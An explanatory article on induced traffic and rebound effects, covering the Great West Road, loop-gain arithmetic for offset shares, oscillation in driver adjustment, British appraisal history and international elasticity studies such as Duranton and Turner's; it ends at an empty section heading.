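# Feedback loops in which optimising one metric changes the conditions it measures

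## What the loop is, and what it is not

When somebody improves one number, such as average journey time or the fuel a car burns per kilometre, the people whose behaviour affects that number often start to behave differently. Their response can offset some or all of the improvement, or more than offset it. Transport planners call this induced demand, and energy economists call it the rebound effect. Both are feedback loops, meaning chains of causes and effects that lead back to where they started. A ministry, a company or a piece of software that picks routes for drivers can set off such a loop.

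One of the earliest official records of the loop concerns the Great West Road, an eight-mile bypass west of London. By 1925 it let traffic avoid Brentford High Street, a narrow stretch of the old coaching route to Bath that was prone to blockages (*M4 and A4*). In the 1930s the civil engineer Sir Charles Bressey surveyed London's roads for the Ministry of Transport, with the architect Sir Edwin Lutyens as his consultant. They reported in 1938 that the new road carried four and a half times the traffic of the old route as soon as it opened. Traffic on the old route did not fall, and the number of vehicles on both roads kept rising. Goodwin (2026) quotes their report in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for Britain's Department for Transport. Planners soon forgot the finding, as Goodwin (2006) complained in *Induced traffic again. And again. And again*.

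Suppose the Ministry had judged the bypass by the time a lorry took to get past Brentford. That time would be the *metric*, the number being measured and improved. The *goal* is what the metric is meant to serve, in this case getting people and goods where they need to go. The new road is the *intervention*. Anyone forecasting its effect had to start from the traffic of the early 1920s, and those drivers had chosen their journeys knowing that Brentford was slow. That slowness was one of the conditions under which the metric would first have been measured, and the bypass removed it. Some trips that had not been worth the wait became worth making. They make up the *induced response*, a change in behaviour that would not have happened without the intervention. A planner who divided the old traffic between the two roads would have left these trips out, even with correct arithmetic.

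### How the parts move

Sterman (2001) argues in *System Dynamics Modeling* that all the behaviour of complicated systems comes from two types of loop. A *balancing loop* counteracts a change, as when an overheated human body sweats and its temperature falls back towards 37 °C. A *reinforcing loop* amplifies a change, as when one child hits another, the other hits back a little harder, and they end up in a fight.

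The Brentford bypass set off a balancing loop. A quicker road attracts traffic, which makes the road slower. Goodwin notes that the same loop also runs in reverse. When a city takes away road space, driving gets slower and some of the traffic disappears.

There was probably also a slower, reinforcing loop. Factories lined the Great West Road in the 1930s and suburbs grew up around it, until the road, built as a bypass, was itself a slow drive through a built-up area. In the 1960s the government bypassed it with the M4 motorway. The first road had brought building, the building brought traffic, and the traffic became a reason to build another road. It is unclear how much of the building the road caused, since London's suburbs were spreading in every direction at the time.

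Reinforcing loops can also work in a planner's favour. If a better bus service attracts passengers whose fares pay for more buses, the service improves further. Goodwin finds that responses to transport policy sometimes strengthen its intended benefits, especially when the policy favours public transport.

*Delay* is the time between an action and its effect. *Places to Intervene in a System*, in Nonprofit Quarterly, includes the environmental scientist Donella Meadows's example of a fourth-floor bath with its water heater in the basement. The bather turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded. According to Sterman, people commonly ignore delays even when they have been told about them, and keep correcting long after they have done enough. Delay also makes early results look better than later ones. Drivers can switch to a new road the day it opens, but families take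 years to move house because of it, so a survey in the first few months will record the gain and miss much of the response.

An *elasticity* measures the strength of the response as the percentage change in one quantity for a one per cent change in another. If a café raises the price of coffee by one per cent and sells half a per cent fewer cups, the elasticity of demand is −0.5. Drivers respond mostly to travel time rather than money, and a road improvement induces more traffic when their demand is more elastic.

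The loop stops at an *equilibrium*, where nobody has reason to change their behaviour further. Sterman's example is an attractive city. People move there, rents rise, and schools and roads become more crowded until the city is no more attractive than anywhere else. Traffic on a road stops growing when the next person considering a trip decides it is not worth the time.

The new equilibrium can lie anywhere between the full direct gain and no gain, or it can be worse than the starting point. A road with added capacity therefore need not fill until it is as slow as before. The *offset share* is the fraction of the direct gain that the response cancels, and it must be measured. Goodwin, who has spent much of his career showing that induced traffic is real, considers it unrealistic that new capacity would instantly fill and return conditions to what they were.

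### Policy resistance and fixes that fail

System dynamics, the discipline that has made the most use of these loops, builds simulation models out of loops, delays and accumulations. Jay Forrester created it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s (Sterman, 2002). In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, a paper based on his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Forrester (1971) warned that programmes to correct social troubles would go on disappointing people until the public understood social systems much better. Much of his evidence came from models. In the best known, a simulation of a city, many familiar urban policies either did nothing or made matters worse. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* acknowledges that the model is still very controversial.

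This came to be known as *policy resistance*, which Sterman defines as the tendency of a system's response to an intervention to defeat that intervention. Meadows (2008), in *Thinking in Systems*, also calls it "fixes that fail" and explains more fully how it works. Several actors watch the same quantity, each has its own target for it, and each pushes harder the further the quantity moves from that target. Her example is the supply of drugs on city streets. When the police cut imports, street prices rise, addicts commit more crimes to pay for drugs, and suppliers use the higher profits to buy planes and boats that evade the patrols. The supply ends up about where it was, and everyone works harder to keep it there.

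Meadows's most serious example is Romania. In the late 1960s, its government banned abortion for women under forty-five to increase the population. The birth rate jumped, and for a while the policy must have looked like a success. Then the rate slowly fell almost to its earlier level, mainly because women resorted to dangerous illegal abortions, and by Meadows's account deaths among mothers tripled. A government that looked only at the birth rate would have seen almost no lasting effect and missed the illegal abortions and the deaths.

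Brentford does not fit this account very well. Romanian families had an aim of their own that conflicted with the government's, whereas the drivers on the Great West Road had no view about how congested it should be. They saw a quicker road and used it, each adding a little to a delay that none of them wanted. The term "policy resistance" covers both situations, but they call for different remedies. Meadows advises a government to stop pushing and look for a larger goal that all the actors share. This is sensible advice when there is an opponent to negotiate with, but the drivers were not resisting anyone.

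Sterman also applies the term loosely. His table of examples includes the fact that the United States spends more on health care than any other country yet lags behind most developed nations in life expectancy. This is a comparison between countries, and it identifies no intervention and no response to one. The word "defeated" also suggests that a policy fails completely, but a loop can cancel just a third of a gain and leave the policy still beneficial.

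### Three outcomes that look alike

A disappointed optimiser may be facing any of three situations, and people often run them together.

In the simplest loop, the metric stays accurate while the conditions change. For the survey of the 1930s, an observer with a stopwatch timed a car along four routes across London. London Inheritance's *Greater London 1937 Highway Development Survey* reports that the car averaged 5.85 miles an hour between Ludgate Circus and Commercial Road. If the Ministry had widened that stretch, and the average had risen to ten before new traffic brought it back to six, every measurement would still have been correct. The money would not have been entirely wasted, either. Goodwin insists that induced travel exists because the people who make it benefit from it, although they also delay everybody else. So the metric can return to its old value while the goal is somewhat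 better served than before.

A metric can also improve without any progress towards the goal. Suppose a driver covers 12,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres, which comes to 960 litres. She buys a car that burns 6 litres per 100 kilometres. If the lower running cost leads her to drive 16,000 kilometres a year, she still burns 960 litres. These figures are invented so that the extra driving cancels the whole saving, and real drivers may respond much less strongly. The brochure figure is accurate, since the new car does use a quarter less fuel per kilometre, but the goal was to reduce total fuel use.

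Low-tar cigarettes are another example. Each one contained less tar and nicotine, so smokers lit more of them, took longer and more frequent drags, and held the smoke in their lungs longer. Sterman says their intake of carcinogens and carbon monoxide rose. That would be a *backfire*, an offset share above 1, where the outcome is worse than if nobody had intervened.

A different problem arises when the metric stops tracking the goal. According to the survey, its chauffeur "had no inducement to attempt to break records". If the Ministry had paid him by his average speed, he would have learned to set out when the streets were emptiest and to take risks at junctions. His recorded speed would have risen while traffic stayed just as slow for every other driver in London, and after a few months the figure would have reflected little besides his tactics. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the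 observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. It can happen without anyone cheating. McGill (2026) argues that organisations which steer by a few indicators, and tie incentives and authority to them, can drift into loops that reinforce a narrow definition of success and become resistant to outside evidence.

The boundaries between the three are not sharp. Litres per kilometre is a fair measure of fuel use until a carmaker games it by tuning its engines for the laboratory test. Still, it helps to identify which of the three has happened before trying to fix anything. A more accurate stopwatch, for example, would not help with a road that has filled up, and it would not have helped with the chauffeur either.

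### What does not count

Many disappointing results involve no such loop. An ordinary side effect does not change anyone's behaviour in a way that affects the metric. Noise from the Great West Road was bad for the people living beside it, but it did not by itself make the road slower. If the noise had driven households further out, and they had then started commuting by car along the same road, it would have become part of a loop. Flood control can have both kinds of effect. Levees stop a river from spreading over its flood plain, which by Sterman's account makes floods more severe. This effect is physical, and a good enough hydraulic model would include it from the start. The induced response is that people build on the flood plain because they believe the levees have made it safe, so a flood destroys more when it comes.

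Measurement error is another possibility to rule out early. On 5 May 1925, the Minister of Transport told the House of Commons that the public had been using the Chiswick end of the new road since the previous June, and that parts of it were temporarily closed for finishing work (Hansard, 1925). Someone who counted vehicles during those closures, and again after the royal opening at the end of the month, would have found a large increase that had nothing to do with people deciding to travel more.

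Growth that would have happened anyway is the hardest thing to separate from a loop. Between 1922 and 1936 the number of motor vehicles in Britain rose by 185 per cent, from one million to more than two and a half million, while the population grew by only about 5 per cent. Almost any main road near London would have become busier in those years, so the long rise in traffic that Bressey and Lutyens described is weak evidence of a response to the bypass. The jump in 1925 is better evidence, because a national trend would not multiply traffic so suddenly. Even so, some of those vehicles had presumably moved from other roads to the west and so added nothing to total traffic.

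The official committee that reviewed the subject for the British government in 1994 asked, in words Goodwin quotes, whether an improvement brings extra traffic that "would not otherwise be there". Answering that requires an estimate of the traffic without the improvement, which can be too high or too low. From about 2002 until 2024, National Highways, the body responsible for England's motorways, looked for induced traffic by comparing the traffic on its finished schemes with the original forecasts. But the national forecasts of that period were too high. If the forecast for a road without the scheme was 100 vehicles, and 100 used it once the scheme was open, the method found no induced traffic, even if similar roads nearby had only reached 90. Goodwin concludes that these evaluations tended to underestimate the effect.

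The opposite mistake is to attribute traffic to a road when that traffic was the reason for building it. Access Magazine's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments* argues that very few studies of induced demand allow for influence in both directions. It cites work at the University of Illinois Chicago on sixty years of data, which found that population growth in metropolitan Chicago explained highway investment a decade later better than highway investment explained population growth. Chicago's highways may still have induced traffic, but finding more cars where there are more lanes is weak evidence of which caused the other. A count on an improved road needs to be compared with a count on a similar road that nobody improved.

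## How much of a gain is lost: the arithmetic of the loop

An analyst needs only two elasticities to work out how much of the time saved by a small change to a congested road will be lost as drivers respond. One measures how travel time on the road changes with traffic, and the other measures how much more people drive when travel time falls.

The road's elasticity, b, is the percentage by which travel time rises when traffic per unit of capacity rises by one per cent. The drivers' elasticity, e, is the percentage by which traffic falls when travel time rises by one per cent. Economists usually write e with a minus sign, but the algebra is shorter without it.

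Suppose a highway authority adds one per cent to the road's capacity. If nobody changed their behaviour, traffic per unit of capacity would fall by about one per cent and travel time by b per cent, which is the direct gain. But the quicker road attracts traffic. Call the increase x per cent once everything has settled. Traffic per unit of capacity has then fallen by only 1 − x per cent, and travel time by b(1 − x) per cent. Drivers respond to this smaller saving, because it is the one they experience, so traffic has risen by e times as much:

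x = e × b × (1 − x)

The product e × b is the *loop gain*, g, which measures the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities around it. Solving for x gives

x = g / (1 + g)

The response has cut the saving from b to b(1 − x), so the offset share equals x, the elasticity of traffic with respect to capacity. Economists can therefore estimate it from how much more people drive when a city gets more road. This helps because comprehensive speed records over long periods do not exist, as Amedi (2026) points out in *Who Drives the Fundamental Law of Road Congestion?* Anas (2025), in *Downs's Law Revisited*, objects that the length of a road network is not its capacity, and that distance driven is not delay. The formula still holds, but the accuracy of an estimate depends on how well it measures capacity.

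### A worked road

Planners commonly relate travel time to traffic with a curve that researchers trace to the US Bureau of Public Roads' *Traffic Assignment Manual for Application with a Large, High Speed Computer* (1964):

time = free-flow time × (1 + 0.15 × (traffic / capacity)⁴)

Free-flow time is how long the trip takes on an empty road. If r is traffic divided by capacity, differentiating the curve gives b = 0.6r⁴ / (1 + 0.15r⁴). This is 0.52 when r is 1, and 1.73 when r is 1.5. The table applies both values of b to a trip with a free-flow time of 20 minutes, when the authority adds one per cent to capacity.

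| Traffic / capacity | e | Loop gain g | Offset share | Seconds saved before the response | Seconds saved after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 36.5 | 19.6 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.63 | 36.5 | 13.4 |

The values of e are illustrative. Anas cites a 1978 study that estimated e at 0.8 in Boston and 0.4 in Louisville, and says later work found elasticities up to ten times lower.

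The same widening loses a larger share of its gain on a more congested road, because each additional car slows the others more. The share lost also grows as people adapt, because e is normally higher in the long run. With e at 1, widening the busier road loses nearly two-thirds of its gain but still saves 13.4 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds on the quieter road, which loses a third. A high offset share on the busier road is therefore a poor reason, by itself, to widen the quieter one instead.

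The measured gain also depends on the metric. When e is exactly 1, widening a road makes trips faster and more numerous in the same proportion, so the total time people spend on the road does not change. A ministry that tracked total hours would record no improvement, even though every trip was faster. Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024), in *Highway traffic in Britain*, note that on a congested road the total falls only if e is below 1.

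The new drivers gain little from a small widening. Suppose 10,000 vehicles a day use the busier road and e is 1, so the extra capacity brings about 63 more trips. Some of these drivers were close to travelling anyway and gain almost the whole 13.4 seconds, while others only just find the trip worth making and gain almost nothing. Transport economists therefore credit them with half the saving on average, which is called the *rule of a half*. The 63 trips are then worth about seven minutes a day in total, while the delay they impose on the original 10,000 vehicles comes to about 64 hours. A larger scheme would give a less lopsided result, because bigger savings are worth more to the people they attract. But according to Goodwin, the British government's committee of 1994 also found that the harm from added congestion usually far exceeded the value of the new trips.

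A load of 1.5 is possible, even though a road cannot carry more than its capacity, because the formula counts all the vehicles trying to get through, including those that have to queue. The definition of capacity has also changed. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) warns that the values 0.15 and 4 belong with *practical capacity*, an obsolete term for the flow at which speeds are about 15 per cent below free flow. Practical capacity is roughly 80 per cent of what the road can really carry, so a road running at its true capacity has a load of 1.25 in the formula, which makes b 1.07. With e at 1, the curve implies an offset share of 0.52, but an analyst who used the modern definition by mistake would predict 0.34.

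Anas works an example with the same curve, in which one per cent more capacity brings 0.66 per cent more trips when e is 0.5 and 0.29 per cent more when e is 0.1. These figures fit g / (1 + g) if b is about 4, the highest value the curve allows. But b reaches 3.9 only when the trip takes forty times as long as on an empty road, so the example must describe either a road close to standstill or a calculation that counts only the delay.

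### Why one balancing loop cannot cancel everything

However large g becomes, g / (1 + g) stays below 1. The extra drivers came because the road was quicker. If they slowed it to its old speed, they would have no reason to use it, and it would speed up again as some of them left.

The arithmetic is the same if the response includes people moving house because the trip is quicker; their moves only make e larger. In *"Downs's Law" under the lens of theory* (2024), the article behind his slides, Anas proves for a series of model cities that added capacity lowers congestion even after the population has grown. Newcomers bid up the price of land in one of these models and bid down wages in another, so the city stops growing before the road is as slow as it was.

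The offset share can only reach 1 if e is infinite, and Amedi describes a way this might happen. Every resident in the model has the same income and tastes, and must pay a fixed sum for a car before driving. While only some residents own cars, they must all be indifferent between owning one and going without, which is true at only one travel time. If travel becomes faster than that, more residents buy cars until the travel time returns to that level, so traffic grows exactly in line with capacity. Once everybody owns a car, there can be no new owners, and the share drops below 1. Amedi's equation for this case is g / (1 + g) written in different symbols.

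The assumption that residents are identical implies that a road would be empty if the trip took slightly longer than the critical time and overflowing if it took slightly less. Goodwin argues that no real group of travellers behaves this way. He also rejects the opposite extreme, an e of zero, because it implies that people would make the trip whatever it cost them. He sat on the 1994 committee, which used both extremes as limiting cases, and now says it was wrong to do so.

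Amedi adds that the share could exceed 1 once residents have different incomes. This does not seem to follow. The road affects these residents only through travel time, so if traffic grew faster than capacity, the trip would be slower than before the widening. Fewer people would then want a car, and owners would drive less, which contradicts the growth in traffic. Some estimates from real roads are above 1, and if they are right, something outside this model must explain them.

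### What could make a road backfire

A demand curve shows how much traffic a road would attract at each travel time. So far, widening the road has only moved drivers along that curve. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute (VTPI) argues that in the long run the curve itself moves outward, because shops and offices spread out along the new roads and people have to drive further to reach the same things.

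Suppose each one per cent of new capacity adds s per cent to the traffic that would use the road at any given travel time. The offset share becomes

(g + s) / (1 + g)

which exceeds 1 only when s exceeds 1. On the quieter road with e at 1, the share is 0.67 if s is 0.5, and 1.33 if s is 1.5. The degree of congestion affects the size of a backfire but has no bearing on whether one occurs. Garcia-López and colleagues state the condition in terms of people and jobs: both would have to grow more than in proportion to road capacity before driving became slower than it was at the start.

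That condition is hard for a whole region to meet, though a single road that opens up empty land might meet it. Official accounts may miss such a case. When a road "unlocks" a housing estate, British appraisals may attribute the estate's traffic to the local plan because the plan already called for the houses. Goodwin considers this inconsistent, especially when the promoters count the same development's economic benefits as benefits of the road.

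A reinforcing loop can also cause a backfire. Goodwin describes one that transport researchers call the vicious circle, or the Downs/Thomson paradox. A wider road draws passengers away from the buses, the bus company cuts services or raises fares, and more passengers take to their cars. Let h be the percentage of extra car traffic that these cuts produce, at a given travel time, for every one per cent by which car traffic has already grown. The offset share is then

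g / (1 + g − h)

A weak reinforcing loop increases the loss but doesn't make the road backfire. On the busier road with e at 1, an h of 0.5 raises the share of the gain lost from 0.63 to 0.78. The road backfires when h is above 1, and at 1.5 the share is 1.41. If h reached 2.73, congestion could no longer limit the loop, and car traffic would keep growing until the buses had no passengers left.

Anas considers a different reinforcing loop, in which a road brings workers to a city, the larger workforce makes everyone more productive, and higher incomes lead to more trips. He calls it far from plausible that this effect would outweigh the direct gain, because one per cent more jobs raises incomes by at most 0.06 per cent.

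### Settling down, swinging and running away

The formula for the offset share describes an equilibrium but does not show whether traffic will reach it. Working that out requires a rule for how drivers adjust. Suppose that in each period drivers respond to the current travel time, and traffic moves a fraction a of the way from its present level to the level that travel time would attract. Its distance from equilibrium is then multiplied by 1 − a(1 + g) each period.

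If a(1 + g) is below 1, traffic approaches equilibrium smoothly. If it is between 1 and 2, traffic overshoots and swings back, by less each time. If it is above 2, the swings grow. The table shows the busier road, with 10,000 vehicles, e equal to 1 and one per cent more capacity. At equilibrium, the road has 63 extra vehicles.

| Period | Extra vehicles, a = 0.2 | Extra vehicles, a = 0.6 | Extra vehicles, a = 0.8 |
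|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 104 | 138 |
| 2 | 50 | 38 | −25 |
| 3 | 57 | 80 | 168 |
| 4 | 61 | 53 | −60 |
| a(1 + g) | 0.55 | 1.64 | 2.18 |

Drivers overshoot because each reacts to the current travel time without allowing for the others who are reacting to it too. When a is 0.8, too many arrive in the first period, and so many leave in the second that the road has less traffic than before the widening. On a real road the swings would not grow for ever, because b falls as the road empties. On the quieter road, where g is 0.52, traffic would settle even if every driver adjusted fully in each period. So a heavy load makes a road more prone to oscillation as well as raising the offset share. A condition of the same form applies to prediction models that engineers retrain on data the models have altered.

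Modellers encounter the problem in traffic assignment programs, which work out which roads drivers will use by repeatedly shifting traffic towards the quicker routes. Goodwin quotes British official guidance on the risk of "an oscillating assignment" if travel time rises too steeply on overloaded roads. Each round of shifting is a step in a calculation, though, and Goodwin cautions against treating it as a day on a real road.

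Models of how travellers actually adjust also give some reason to worry about real roads. *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020) analyses drivers whose apps reroute them according to live congestion. It finds that the equilibrium can be only marginally stable, meaning that after a disturbance traffic stays near it but may keep oscillating instead of settling. *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (2026) has a stronger result, for travellers who time their trips to avoid a queue. It proves that exactly one equilibrium exists, but under a wide family of plausible day-to-day adjustments the queue does not converge to it, however close to it the travellers start. Both results are mathematical, so they show that perpetual swings are possible but not how common they are.

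Goodwin suspects that nobody may ever observe a road in equilibrium. Conditions vary from day to day, and a bad morning prompts some drivers to try another hour or route. He thinks these quick responders keep a crowded network tolerable. The arithmetic is consistent with that, as long as not too many of them respond to the same jam at once.

Slow adjustment is probably the more common problem for anyone evaluating a scheme. The 1994 committee concluded that induced traffic may double between the first and fifth years after a road opens. In the smooth case, it doubles if about 48 per cent of the remaining distance to equilibrium closes each year. A survey after one year would then measure slightly less than half of the eventual response. A survey after three years, the interval National Highways has adopted for its evaluations, would measure 86 per cent.

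### Where the formula stops working

The formula holds only for small changes, because b changes as a road gets emptier. Suppose the authority adds 50 per cent to the capacity of the busier road, with e still at 1. The trip took 35.2 minutes before the work. It would take 23.0 minutes if traffic stayed the same, but takes 27.8 once drivers respond. Their response cancels 39 per cent of the gain, well below the 63 per cent given by the small-change formula, because the widening has removed much of the congestion that made each extra car add so much delay.

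A single value of e also represents many different people. British guidance generally assumes that total freight traffic is fixed, which gives vans and lorries an e of zero. Goodwin considers the evidence strong enough to call this assumption simply wrong. If vans and lorries made up a fifth of the traffic on the busier road, and actually had the same e of 1 as everyone else, the assumption would lower the predicted offset share from 0.63 to 0.58.

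Finally, the elasticities change over time. Drivers respond to fuel and parking costs as well as travel time, so a rise in the price of petrol makes travel time a smaller part of what they weigh up and lowers e. In Amedi's model, the response also weakens sharply once there is nobody left to buy a first car, so an elasticity measured while a country was still acquiring cars may be too high for the same country a generation later.

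## More road capacity, more traffic

When a motorway gains a lane, some drivers change their habits the next morning, and others only when they next buy a car or move house.

### Who responds, and how soon

People who had been avoiding the worst of the jam react first. Suppose a nurse who starts work at nine leaves home at half past six, because by half past seven the road is barely moving. If an extra lane speeds it up, she can leave an hour later, and so can everyone else who had been leaving early. Other drivers return from the back streets they had been using, and some rail and bus passengers start to drive. An encyclopedia article, *Downs–Thomson paradox*, lists these changes in departure time, route and mode of transport as the immediate effects of adding capacity.

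Goodwin expects changes of mode to take longer, two to five years and perhaps ten. Both can be right, because a commuter who already owns a car can give up the train immediately, while someone without a car has to buy one first.

Drivers who change their hour or route do not necessarily add to the day's traffic, and planners do not usually count these changes as induced traffic. They can still refill the road at eight in the morning, so peak-hour speed may fall back before anyone makes an extra trip. An official who watched only that speed would not notice that some drivers now get more sleep because they no longer leave early to avoid congestion.

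People also travel further and more often. A family drives past the local shop to a cheaper one across town, or visits the grandparents every weekend instead of once a month. Goodwin points out that many firms with service vans will also add another call to the day if they can fit it in.

The slowest responses involve large purchases and moves. Goodwin suggests roughly three years for changes of workplace and seven for changes of home. The timing of new offices, warehouses and housing estates depends on how long they take to plan and build. Car ownership can also adjust slowly, and Goodwin cites research in which it took twenty years to respond fully to a change in income.

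Goodwin warns against using the standard forecasting models to infer how quickly traffic responds to added road capacity. They calculate one equilibrium with the added capacity and one without it, as though everybody adjusted at once, so their results don't show how long the adjustment takes. The evidence on timing comes from studies that followed traffic and travellers over several years.

### Two versions of Downs's law

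The American economist Anthony Downs published "The law of peak-hour expressway congestion" in 1962, and economists still disagree about how to interpret the law. In Amedi's version, traffic grows in proportion to capacity until peak-hour speed returns to its original level. In Anas's reading, an expressway fills to its maximum flow and traffic slows to below the speed its engineers consider best, but congestion still declines both there and on the competing streets.

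Much of the confusion about whether a new road helped comes from comparing it with different things. Suppose a drive into town takes an hour on ordinary streets. An expressway opens and fills up at rush hour until the drive takes forty minutes, although its designers had hoped for twenty-five. The expressway is badly congested by their standard, but drivers still get to work twenty minutes sooner than before. Congestion on a new road therefore doesn't prove that the road failed to help. To show that, a researcher would have to find that the drive had gone back to an hour and would not have taken even longer without the expressway.

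### How British officials stopped counting induced traffic

Britain's Ministry of Transport once treated induced traffic as routine. In its 1968 manual, the ministry reported that large schemes had often generated 5 to 25 per cent more traffic than the normal forecast. By 1971 road planners could learn how to allow for this extra traffic from an influential textbook.

In the late 1970s, the Ministry decided that new capacity made no material difference to traffic volume, except in a few special cases, such as new estuary crossings. Goodwin knows of no published evidence for this decision and has been unable to find its exact date. He mentions two suggested motives, which were to simplify the modelling and to strengthen the case for roads that officials thought essential.

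In 1980 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the government's position that objectors could not challenge traffic forecasts at a public inquiry into a road, in effect because the forecasts were government policy. Throughout the 1980s and into the early 1990s, appraisals of major roads normally assumed no induced traffic, although researchers at the Greater London Council and elsewhere were collecting evidence against this assumption. In 1989 the government published its highest traffic forecasts yet and a much larger road-building programme called *Roads for Prosperity*.

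Goodwin sat on the Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA), an official committee that took up the question in 1992 and reported in March 1994. It examined traffic growth on improved roads and their alternatives, surveys of drivers, studies of demand and tests of existing models. Each method had its own weaknesses, but together they led the committee to roughly the view the Ministry had held in 1968.

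The committee also reported tests on models of Cardiff, Belfast, Norwich and other cities, which implied that a small change in traffic could make a large difference to a scheme's economic benefit where roads were already congested. Assuming fixed traffic exaggerated the benefit in two ways. Planners assumed traffic would keep growing on the unimproved road even after it had become slow enough to put people off, which made conditions without the scheme look worse than they would have been. They also left out the new traffic on the improved road, which made conditions with the scheme look better than they would have been.

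Later evidence has supported the committee's view that induced traffic exists but has not settled how much to expect. Goodwin quotes a 2018 review for the Department for Transport by Dunkerley and colleagues, which found that estimates varied too much to give a reliable figure for England's main roads.

### American cities and nineteenth-century explorers

Counting vehicles on one improved road shows little about traffic across a city, because some of the vehicles have come from other roads. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) therefore measured the total distance driven in 228 American metropolitan areas, using federal records of lanes and traffic for 1983, 1993 and 2003 and national surveys of household travel.

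In the average area, driving on interstate highways rose by 105 per cent over those twenty years, while the length of interstate lanes rose by only 12 per cent and the population by 26 per cent. Even if traffic had grown in proportion to the new lanes, they would explain only a small part of the increase, so the raw trend cannot show how much driving the new lanes caused.

Governments may also have built roads in response to growth, as the Chicago research suggested, which would make roads appear to attract more traffic than they do. If governments instead built roads to support declining cities, roads would appear to attract less traffic than they do.

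Duranton and Turner tackled the problem in three ways. They compared different cities in the same year, allowing for differences in population, geography and income. They also compared each city with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent features such as a harbour or a mountain range. Finally, they used *instrumental variables*, which are factors that affected how much road a city received but should not otherwise affect how much people drive there now.

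Their instruments were the routes of major exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the main railway lines of 1898, and the routes in a preliminary plan for the interstate network. An explorer in 1840 could not have known where roads would be congested in 1993, but a mountain pass that was easy to cross then might also suit a highway. Cities on such routes therefore tend to have more interstate for reasons unrelated to their present traffic. If they also have more driving than otherwise similar cities, the roads are a likely cause.

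The instruments could still produce biased estimates. A railway junction of 1898 may have grown into an industrial city whose firms need many lorries, regardless of its later highways. Duranton and Turner argue that their three methods rely on different features of the data, so if the methods agree, all three would have to be wrong by a similar amount for the conclusion to fail.

The results did agree. Driving on interstates rose about one for one with the length of interstate lanes. The preferred estimate of the elasticity was 1.03, whereas earlier studies, many of them confined to California, had generally found between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity was probably a little lower for other major urban roads, but the evidence for those roads is weaker because the instruments could not be applied to them.

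The extra traffic came from residents driving more, businesses running more vehicles, and people moving to cities with plenty of roads. Duranton and Turner were surprised that little of it came from other roads. If most of the new interstate traffic had come from city streets, those streets would have become less congested, and drivers there would have benefited even if the interstates stayed slow.

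They also found no evidence that public transport reduces the total distance driven. This fits the same loop, because a driver who switches to a train leaves road space that another driver can fill.

### Results from other countries

Amedi reviews studies that used the same general approach elsewhere. Expressways in Japanese and European cities attracted traffic at least roughly in proportion to their length, and so did urban roads in China. In the Netherlands, widening intercity motorways brought substantial new traffic, but proportionally less than the extra capacity. Goodwin adds a recent study of Gujrat Division in Pakistan, which found an elasticity of 0.6.

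| Place | Roads | Elasticity of driving | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Interstates in metropolitan areas | About 1 | Duranton and Turner |
| Japan | National expressways | About 1 or higher | Amedi |
| Europe | Urban expressways | About 1 or higher | Amedi |
| China | All urban roads | About 1 | Amedi |
| Netherlands | Widened intercity motorways | Below 1 | Amedi |
| Pakistan | Roads in Gujrat Division | 0.6 | Goodwin |
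| Israel, urban areas | Roads within 10 km of home | 0.75 | Amedi |
| Israel, other areas | Roads within 10 km of home | 0.12, not clearly above zero | Amedi |

The type of project may explain some of the variation. Hsu and Zhang, who studied the Japanese expressways, suggest that traffic can grow faster than road length when a new route reaches places the old network did not serve. People then make trips they could hardly have made before. A widened motorway still goes to the same places, which may be one reason the Dutch figure is lower.

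Chang, Indra and Maiti reanalysed Duranton and Turner's American data and again found an average elasticity close to 1, but the response varied widely between cities. The national average may therefore be a poor forecast for a particular city.

### Can traffic really keep pace with capacity?

Anas argues that an elasticity of 1 is impossible under any realistic assumptions about how people travel, because studies of travellers find that demand responds only weakly to travel time. On the busier road in the earlier example, the response he cites for Boston would cancel 58 per cent of the gain, and the response he cites for Louisville would cancel 41 per cent.

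The theory is sound, but it does not rule out an elasticity of 0.95, which would be very hard to distinguish from 1 in real data and would leave drivers with a twentieth of the original gain. Anas can conclude that the response is much smaller than that only if the studies of travellers describe how a whole city behaves in the long run.

That is doubtful, because such studies usually concern people whose home, job and car stay the same. In an earlier version of their work, *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2009) estimated the demand for driving across entire cities and found it very elastic. Traffic in a city can grow strongly even if existing drivers hardly change how much they drive, because newcomers, hauliers and first-time car owners add to it. Anas's models do allow for newcomers, but never enough to cancel the whole gain.

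In his own simulation of Chicago, 20 per cent more road capacity led to only 2 per cent more driving over thirty years, an elasticity of about 0.1. But most of the capacity went to the outer suburbs, and expanding roads with little congestion should attract little new traffic. Amedi's figure of 0.12 for less built-up parts of Israel is almost the same. Neither result shows what would happen in a crowded city centre.

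Anas also objects that Duranton and Turner measured distance when they should have measured delay. Suppose a commuter spends 40 minutes driving 10 kilometres on city streets, and a new expressway lets her take a 20-kilometre route in 25 minutes. She drives twice as far but saves 15 minutes, an improvement that a researcher who looked only at distance would miss. In one of Anas's models, widening the road to an inner suburb reduces both congestion and the distance people drive, because it encourages them to move closer to work.

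This is a good reason to distrust distance as a metric, but it probably does not explain the American result. If many commuters had moved from city streets to expressways, street traffic should have fallen, and Duranton and Turner found little evidence that it did.

Fewer studies measure speed directly. Amedi cites work by Akbar and colleagues which found that traffic at congested times was no faster in cities with more major roads, both in India and around the world. This supports Duranton and Turner, although governments may have built more roads where congestion was already bad, which would hide some of the benefit. He also cites Kim's study of roadworks on Californian freeways, which found that speeds rose afterwards but additional traffic soon cancelled the improvement. That study concerned road quality, so it is only indirect evidence about adding lanes.

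### Second cars in Israel

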